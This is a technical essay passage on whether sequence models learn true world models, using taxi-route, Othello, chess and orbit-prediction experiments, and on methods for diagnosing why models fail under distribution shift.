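Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect-4 to explain how nearly perfect predictions can coexist with a wrong world model. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows, and a "model" ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of possible boards with no full column is

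$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 99.3\%.$$

On all of these boards, every move the model could make is legal, yet the model contains no information about the board.

Longer sequences expose the problem. Suppose two boards are identical except that the first column holds 500 disks on one and 501 on the other. The same next moves are legal on both, but only the first board has room for 500 more disks in that column. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states, guarantees that some sequence of moves separates any two states that are really different. Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests:

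- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same intersection with the same destination ahead. Any continuation that the model allows after one should also be allowed after the other.
- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model also separates. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

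A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The Connect-4 model passes the compression test perfectly, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. The taxi models scored as follows:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
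| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of the low scores exaggerate the errors. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would have poor recall, because it would give zero probability to legal turns that waste distance. The compression test is strict because a pair of histories fails if any of 30 sampled continuations reveals a mismatch. If continuations average 25 turns, the test compares 750 predictions per pair, and a mismatch in one prediction per thousand would make about half the pairs fail. The score of 0.50 for random walks doesn't mean half the map is wrong. When the test covered only the next turn, the same model scored 100%.

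### Forced detours

A test with detours measures the practical consequences more directly. While a model was generating a route, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. Anyone with a correct map could find a new route. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid, by how often the team forced a detour:

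| Training routes | Training tokens | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Even the model trained on random walks did worse when every detour was the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With such detours at 75% of turns, only 51% of its routes were valid.

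Detours don't change which turns are legal, so they are a covariate shift. They produce histories that never appear in shortest-path training data, and many rules for continuing those histories fit that data equally well, including rules that have little to do with the map. Random walks include wasteful turns and many different routes to the same intersection, so a rule that depends on anything other than the taxi's position and destination would usually predict these walks less well.

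This supports Narang's distinction between more data and richer data, but richness was not the only difference between the models. The random walks were also the largest data set, and the model trained on them had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 89 million for the one trained on shortest paths. The noisy shortest paths help separate these explanations because they are nearly the same kind of data as the shortest paths. The model trained on them also had 1.5 billion parameters, and it had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, yet it coped no better with detours.

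### Othello and chess

The contrast was even sharper in Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an 8×8 grid. Vafa and colleagues tested two transformers that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on synthetic games made up of random legal moves. Here a detour replaces the model's move with another legal one, and the last three columns give the share of games that stayed legal throughout:

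| Training games | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | Detours at 1% of moves | Detours at 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 1% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Strong players avoid bad moves, so championship records give little evidence of whether a missing move is illegal or just bad. Synthetic games include bad moves as readily as good ones, which makes the rules much easier to infer, though these games are poorer evidence about how to win.

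Random games do not always have this advantage. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained transformers of equal size on different sets of chess games. Those trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play 1,000 games against various opponents. The strongest opponent always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. The table shows how often the models made an illegal move at some point in the game:

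| Training games | Opponent plays random legal moves | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 11% | just under 40% |
| 16 million human games, tested after 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The first three rows come from games that began with openings from the model's own training set. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model trained on human games did well because it steered play back towards familiar positions. In the last row, this model failed far more often when games began from unfamiliar positions, which supports their suspicion. It still failed no more often than the model trained on random games, but the two models' starting positions were not comparable.

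Even 10 million random games may have been too few, because chess has more complicated rules than Othello and failures fell substantially as the number of random games grew. Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data, although the rules of chess do not depend on the move number.

### Different training on the same routes

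The training procedure also affects how well a model handles detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the taxi random walks for six passes, because performance had not leveled off after one. With detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study, and its compression score was 0.65 instead of 0.50. Part of the original failure therefore probably came from stopping training too soon.

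Teoh and colleagues then added a second training objective, which required the network's next internal state to be predictable from its current internal state and the next turn. A transformer can normally look back at the entire history, so it has little need to summarise it. The new objective rewards a compact summary, such as the taxi's current position and destination. On the same data, it raised the share of valid routes under detours to 95% and the compression score to 0.71.

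Two other objectives require the network to predict several turns ahead. One gave 95% valid routes with a compression score of 0.64, and the other gave 87% with a score of 0.32. The second network did slightly better under detours than the ordinary transformer, despite having half the transformer's compression score. A low compression score therefore does not reliably indicate that a model will fail when rerouted.

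*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) challenges the conclusion that the random-walk model had a bad map. A map reconstructed from a model's routes can be impossible even when its internal map is right, because the network may sometimes lose track of its position or choose a wrong turn. The paper examined the network's internal activity and found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Targeted changes to that activity showed that the network uses the map to navigate. This is stronger evidence about the network's internal structure than a map reconstructed from its mistakes. However, the result concerns the random-walk model, which already handled most detours, so it does not explain the failures of the models trained on shortest paths.

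### Accurate orbits and false force laws

The same question arises for continuous systems, which, unlike a street map, have infinitely many states. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of their positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance in position ($R^2$ > 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

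Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had learned anything like Newton's law. They devised an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network generalises when it has to learn a new task from very few examples. The steps are:

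1. Create a small data set in which the output depends only on the true state of the system.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it and record the predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat with many such data sets, and check whether the predictions depend on the true state.

For a system with finitely many states and yes-or-no outputs, let $\phi(x)$ be the true state for input $x$ and $m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on data set $D$. Before rescaling, the two scores are

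$$\Pr\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr\big[m_D(x)\neq m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

The first measure is high if the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and the second is high if it often gives different answers for inputs in different states. The orbit test used a continuous version, with 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The state consisted of the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

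The team also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a sun and a planet. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance between them. Newton's law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was

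$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big),$$

which does not depend on distance at all. As a check, the team applied the same search to predictions from a simple nearest-neighbour method that had access to the true state. It recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe predictions from the same fine-tuned network. A more cautious reading is that the predictions follow no simple law, so the search returns whatever formula happens to fit each sample. Either way, the results are strong evidence that the fine-tuned network does not apply Newton's law.

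Another possible objection is that the orbits do not contain enough information. When a light planet orbits a heavy sun, the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects the orbit, so it can't be identified from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose positions do reveal the masses. The search then returned $F\propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, so unidentifiable masses can't be the whole explanation.

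Fine-tuning may distort the result because it changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation can corrupt a model's internal representation of physics. A network could in principle represent forces before fine-tuning and still predict them badly afterwards.

### What the networks learned instead

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the full board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it predicted allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Networks were also worse at distinguishing two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Training to predict the next move had apparently favoured the parts of the board that affect which moves are legal.

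The networks had still learned a considerable amount about the board. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for the same network without pretraining. A network can contain much useful information about a state without generalising strictly according to that state.

The type of network also mattered. In a simpler test, the sequences described a walker moving left and right among five positions. Every network's top prediction was a legal move, but the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of the sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same data.

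### Coordinates as unrelated symbols

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit experiment failed because of specific design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as language models do with words. Each token began with a random list of numbers, so the network started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It had to learn the geometry of space from the sequences.

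Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from its tokens had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The bins ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An $R^2$ of 0.86 over this range leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The network predicted positions far more precisely, so it must have represented them more accurately in some nonlinear form. Still, a force that depends on distance is harder to learn from such distorted coordinates.

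In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, more training data and fewer bins both improved the learned geometry. Liu and colleagues summarise the effect as

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins reduces the unexplained variance by about 60%, and doubling the data reduces it by about 55%. The benefit of more data shrank in larger experiments.

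Feeding the network ordinary numbers instead of tokens avoids the problem but creates another. When the network predicts many steps ahead, it has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, and small errors grow until the predicted planet flies away or falls into the sun. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. Networks that used ordinary numbers then predicted better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of data, but they still did not represent forces precisely.

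### Two ways to predict the same orbit

The remaining factor was the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's law needs only a short context. If the positions are a short time $\Delta t$ apart, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx2\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{previous}}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_{\text{now}}}{|\vec r_{\text{now}}|^3}.$$

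The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Suppose $GM=1$, $\Delta t=0.2$ and the planet moves in a circle of radius 1. If it is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as the next position. The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

Kepler's approach gives the same answer in a different way. It uses the earlier positions to work out the ellipse, then continues along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity, the force on the planet and the shape and orientation of its ellipse:

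| Context length | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the ellipse | Error in predicting later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

Both structures fit the same orbits, so accurate prediction does not show which one a network has learned. The context length influenced which one networks tended to learn, much as a selection rule determines which interpolator is chosen. A developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would have picked the one that represents ellipses. It predicts better because a curve based on many positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation based on two.

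The two approaches can give different predictions under distribution shift. Suppose something pushes the planet sideways halfway through the record. The force calculation can continue correctly from two positions after the push, but an ellipse fitted to the entire record would mix two different orbits. Liu and colleagues expect that a network based on forces would generalise much further from its training data, but they compared prediction errors on ordinary orbits, which does not test this.

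A context of two also works partly because they simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass, so the planet's current position alone determines the gravitational pull. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the suns' masses varied by a factor of ten. Two positions give the planet's approximate speed but not the strength of the sun's pull, so a network would need at least a third position to solve the original problem. The general advice to use a short context may still be right.

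### What linear probes can establish

The evidence that one network relies on forces and the other on ellipses is limited because it comes from linear probes. If every sun has the same mass, two positions are enough to determine both the ellipse and the force. Both networks therefore had enough information to calculate either, and the probes show only which quantity was easier to decode linearly. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an analyst must already know which quantity to look for, and that a network can represent force without representing Newton's equations explicitly.

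A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the chessboard from their networks' internal activity, then compared the changes in activity that would improve the probe's reading with those that would improve the prediction of the next move. The two kinds of change were almost completely unrelated. They also tested the networks against an opponent that targeted the probe. When this opponent provoked illegal moves from the networks trained on the largest datasets, fewer than one in five of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. The probe usually read the features that made the move illegal correctly, but the network still made the move.

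A network can also represent the current state correctly and still mispredict what happens next. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show this with a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole. They gave a planning program the exact state but added noise to its predictions of how the state would change. A probe for the state still had an $R^2$ of 1, but the program's performance fell as the noise increased.

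They found a related problem in TD-MPC2, a system that learns to control simulated machines. When it learned from camera images, it performed well on the pole task and a similar pendulum task, even though it predicted future states poorly. They then removed the components that estimate rewards and choose actions directly, and planned using only the learned predictions. Performance dropped sharply, so the removed components had been compensating for a bad model of the dynamics.

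Changing a quantity represented in a network and observing the effect on the output is a stronger test than just reading the quantity from the network. *World Modeling in Transformers* used such interventions to connect the taxi model's internal street map to its choices. For orbits, a researcher could take the network that has a context of two, alter the force it represents, and check whether the predicted position moves by the amount Newton's law implies.

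## How to tell which cause is at work

Changing one thing at a time also helps to find out why a model fails. Suppose a developer has a model that does well on the source but badly on the target or under attack. The developer can add source data, enlarge the model class, retrain with a different random seed or penalty, add labelled data from new settings, or train on a robust objective, which minimises the worst-case loss over a stated set of changes. The theorems and worked examples above suggest how each step should affect the target error or the robust error:

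| Cause | More data of the same kind | Larger model class | New seed or regularisation | Data from new settings | Robust objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified class | Error levels off | Error falls if the new class is closer to the truth | Little change | Helps in the new settings, often at the expense of the old | Compromise between settings |
| Too little data | Error keeps falling | Error usually rises | Seed matters little; a suitable penalty helps somewhat | Helps quickly where the source has few examples | Limited help without more data |
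| Data that cannot reveal the structure | No help | No reliable effect | Target scores may vary while source scores stay equal | A few examples can be enough | Helps only if the allowed changes separate the rival explanations |
| Training rule that picks a fragile fit | Helps if the class stays the same size | Can help or harm | The right penalty helps; a new seed may not | Helps by ruling out fragile fits | Helps, often at little cost in ordinary accuracy |
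| Fragile best predictor | No help | No help | No help unless ordinary accuracy falls | Helps if the fragile features mislead there | Helps, but lowers ordinary accuracy |

A bad training rule is easy to confuse with uninformative data, because in both cases many functions fit the training examples equally well. Adding source data can help distinguish them. In the Fourier example of Narang and colleagues, where the training rule is at fault, enough extra inputs eliminate every alias. If the data are uninformative because two features agree in every example, adding more such examples won't help determine which feature matters.

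Training the original model class on labelled source and target data together tests for misspecification more directly than enlarging the class does. If one model does well on both, the joint error is small and the class is not the main problem. If training finds no such model, the class may be too small, or the distribution of outputs for a given input may differ between source and target. In the second case, a larger class would fail too.

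### Where the tests mislead

Enlarging a model usually also changes which function training produces. In the earlier example with two equal features, where the correct output is $x_1$, gradient descent from zero gave each feature a weight of 0.5, and the target error was 0.5. If we add a third input that is an exact copy of $x_1$, each input gets a weight of 1/3, so $x_1$ and its copy together get 2/3, and the target error falls to 0.22. The error falls only because training now puts more total weight on $x_1$, since the new model can represent exactly the same functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the old one. With a copy of $x_2$ instead, the error would have risen to 0.89. A larger neural network can represent more functions and also has a different inductive bias, so an improvement with size does not establish that the smaller model was misspecified.

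A data set that is too small can look like one that would be uninformative at any size. If the shop described earlier changed its price on one random day in 10,000, doubling its records from 1,000 to 2,000 days would leave it without a single price change about 82% of the time. The extra records would then contain no information about the price effect, although several million days would be enough to estimate it. The opposite mistake is also possible, because larger data sets often come from more varied sources, and an improvement credited to the amount of data may come from its variety.

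Adding data from new settings is a good remedy, but it helps in nearly every row of the table, so an improvement does little to show which cause is at work. Comparing models trained from different seeds can mislead when they all share an inductive bias, as the language models of Qin and colleagues did. A drop in ordinary accuracy after robust training doesn't necessarily mean that the best predictor is fragile, since Carmon and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy with more photographs.

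Causes also occur together, so it often makes more sense to ask how much each one contributes than which one is responsible. In the scaling laws for adversarial training, for example, network size and data each accounted for about half of the loss above the floor.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

A developer can partly diagnose a failure under distribution shift without retraining the model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the rise in a model's error into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in how the output depends on the inputs. The method needs enough labelled examples from the target distribution to test the model, but not enough to train a new one.

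Let $r_S(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ when outputs follow the source, and $r_T(x)$ its average loss there when they follow the target. Nobody can compare the two at an input that occurs in only one distribution. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $M$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$m(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

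The change in risk is then a sum of three parts:

$$R_T-R_S=\underbrace{\mathbb E_M[r_S]-\mathbb E_{P_S}[r_S]}_{\text{inputs: source to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_M[r_T-r_S]}_{\text{output given input}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{P_T}[r_T]-\mathbb E_M[r_T]}_{\text{inputs: shared to target}}.$$

Return to the clinic and its rule "symptom means disease", and suppose that both kinds of shift happen at once. The share of patients with the symptom rises from 20% to 60%, and the share of those patients who have the disease falls from 80% to 60%. In the formula for $M$, patients with the symptom get 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 and the others get 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.27, so the symptom has a share of 36% in the shared distribution:

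| | Patients with the symptom | Error with the symptom | Error without it | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 20% | 10% | 12.0% |
| Shared inputs, source outputs | 36% | 20% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Shared inputs, target outputs | 36% | 40% | 10% | 20.8% |
| Target | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28.0% |

The error rises by 16 percentage points. The two input parts contribute 1.6 and 7.2 points, and the conditional shift contributes the other 7.2.

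Real inputs have too many dimensions for this direct calculation, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Given equal numbers of each, it would assign a patient with the symptom a 75% chance of coming from the target. Each such patient then gets a weight of 75% in the source sample and the remaining 25% in the target sample. These weights make the inputs in both samples resemble the shared distribution.

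The split is partly a convention. The conditional shift would contribute 4 points if the clinic measured it on the old mix of patients and 12 points on the new mix. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little. In the clinic, using the smaller of the two frequencies in place of the formula gives 6.7 points instead of 7.2.

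Cai and colleagues tested the method by predicting from census records whether people had a job. In one test, they left education out of the records, trained a model on West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a conditional shift, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. In a second test, they trained a model only on people up to the age of 25 and applied it to the general population. The largest part of the loss came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, more of the loss came from inputs that were present in training but more common in the general population, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69%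 to 80%. Cai and colleagues constructed these shifts, so they knew the right diagnosis in advance, which a developer normally would not.

The decomposition shows which kind of shift raised the error, but not why the model did worse under it. When the clinic faced a pure covariate shift, the whole increase came from changed inputs, and no better rule existed. A misspecified model class, or too few training examples of the inputs that became common, could produce an increase of the same size. The developer still needs the tests in the first table to tell these causes apart.

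The result also depends on what counts as the input. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a network on satellite images so that its internal features are similar on source and target data. When they used those features as the input, the part of the performance drop due to changed inputs was smaller than for an ordinary network, as intended. But the part due to a changed relationship between inputs and labels was much larger, and the network did no better on the target overall.

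### Conditional shifts in tables of records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the decomposition to five tabular data sets on people and traffic. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target. Conditional shift accounted for most of the drop in 80% of these pairs by one count in the paper, and in 87% by another.

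The table below shows seven of the shifts. The last column is the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings:

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
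| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California because the natural shifts included so few clear covariate shifts. They suspect that missing inputs explain the pattern. For example, a census record does not describe the local economy, just as the clinic's data did not record the virus, so people with identical records can have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so conditional shift is less likely. Consistent with this, *Understanding out-of-distribution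 accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that a larger share of confusing images was a major source of the accuracy drop in image classification.

The 169 pairs come from a handful of tasks and reuse many of the same places, so they are not independent evidence. Liu and colleagues also found little sign of conditional shift in five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups. How common conditional shift is therefore depends on which differences one studies, and it seems especially likely between places.

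*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the paper, also complicates the last column of the table of tests. In it, robust objectives did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the choice of distributions to guard against. A robust objective may fail to help because it guarded against the wrong shifts, so its failure does not rule out a fragile best predictor. A small labelled sample from the target, used to choose among models, was often more valuable.

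### When source and target accuracy rise together

The low $R^2$ values are striking because image classifiers usually show a much closer relation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on source and target. After they rescaled both accuracies to give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly for many shifts. The $R^2$ was 0.997 for a new test set modelled on CIFAR-10, 0.996 for one modelled on ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

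Training on more source data, changing model size, adjusting the regularisation or stopping early moved models along the line but not off it. This affects how to read the table of tests. Suppose models with 85% accuracy on the source typically reach 70% on the target, and models with 95% typically reach 85%. If extra data raise a model's source accuracy from 85% to 95%, its target error halves. But on such a line, any other way of reaching 95% would have done the same, so the improvement doesn't show that a shortage of data caused the gap between source and target. Checking whether a change raises target accuracy by more than the line predicts is more informative.

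The line also limits how much underspecification can matter for these shifts, because models with equal source accuracy have nearly equal target accuracy. Underspecification clearly does matter on other shifts, such as the one between hospitals in the Camelyon17 tissue images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Large differences remained when they averaged the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds cannot be the only cause. Strongly altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

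*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks do not test for harm from spurious cues. ("Misspecified" here describes the benchmarks, not a model class.) Some researchers had taken the close relation between source and target accuracy as evidence that such harm is rare in practice. Suppose a classifier that uses only the bird in a photograph is right 85% of the time everywhere, and one that uses only the background is right 95% of the time on the source. If the background classifier is still right 90% of the time on the target, it is more accurate on both, and the benchmark rewards using the background. If it is right only half the time on the target, the bird classifier is more accurate there. According to an earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal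 Representation Learning*, a benchmark can test for this harm only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak on the target, in which case source and target accuracy no longer have a strong positive correlation.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, and a test set from another hospital would not expose this failure if its patients also had tubes.

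Salaudeen and colleagues found a close relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data in most of the widely used benchmarks they examined. These benchmarks are still useful. For example, satellite images from later years are a real shift, and a close relation there is good evidence that spurious cues did not change the ranking of models on that shift. It is not evidence about a shift in which a cue disappears.

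Averaging over the target data can also conceal the harm, according to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays and tested them on images from a different hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on the source data and accuracy on all the target images had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a large subset of the target images on which this correlation was as negative as possible, using some models for the search and others to check the result. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

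Both correlations are possible because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. If a 10-point gain in source accuracy comes with a 1-point loss on 77% of the target images and a 15-point gain on the rest, overall target accuracy still rises by about 2.7 points. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including those affecting the lining of the lungs.

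A search for negative correlations can find some by chance, and checking them on separate models guards against this. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The subsets found by the search ranged from 6% of a set of drawings and photographs to half of a set of online comments. Spurious cues are one possible explanation, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

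### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

The best language models now answer elementary questions so accurately that average scores show little of what distinguishes them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how consistently 18 models answer. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

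The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on every try at every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were independent and occurred 3% of the time, a model would get all 16 answers right (four tries at each of four questions) for only 61% of families. The actual scores are much higher, which suggests that errors cluster in particular families, so the models have specific weaknesses as well as occasional lapses.

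The question and the model's weights stay the same across the repeated tries, so neither a distribution shift nor a different training seed can explain why one answer is right and another wrong. The immediate reason is that the model assigns some probability to a wrong answer and sometimes produces it. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for at least one success in four tries, the five best models solved every family. A model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would succeed at least once in four tries on only 68% of individual questions. The models can therefore produce the right answers, which rules out the crudest form of misspecification, but their model class may still contain no setting of the weights that produces them reliably.

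A fragile best predictor is also unlikely to explain the errors. The questions have clear answers that people find easily, so a model can be right about one variant without being wrong about another. The variants are not strictly adversarial perturbations either, because nobody chose them to defeat the particular model under test, and a variant can have a different correct answer from the original. However, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection probably makes error rates on the exam higher than on easy questions in general.

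The exam results cannot separate the remaining causes, because the 18 models differ in data, size and training all at once. The most useful clue is that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning reduced these errors much less than errors involving text and symbols. Longer reasoning does not change the weights, so the errors it removes came from how the model used what it had already learned. Many of the visual errors probably arise earlier, when the network converts the picture into its internal representation.

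That conversion could fail for several of the reasons in the table. The network might be unable to represent small details precisely enough, or it might have seen too few pictures that require careful counting. The captions it learned from might rarely depend on such details, in which case more captions of the same kind would not help. Or training might have produced a representation that discards the details even though the pictures and captions were sufficient. To find out, a developer could retrain the model several times, changing only one thing each time: the resolution of its visual input, the number of ordinary captioned pictures, the share of captions that depend on small details, or the training penalty.
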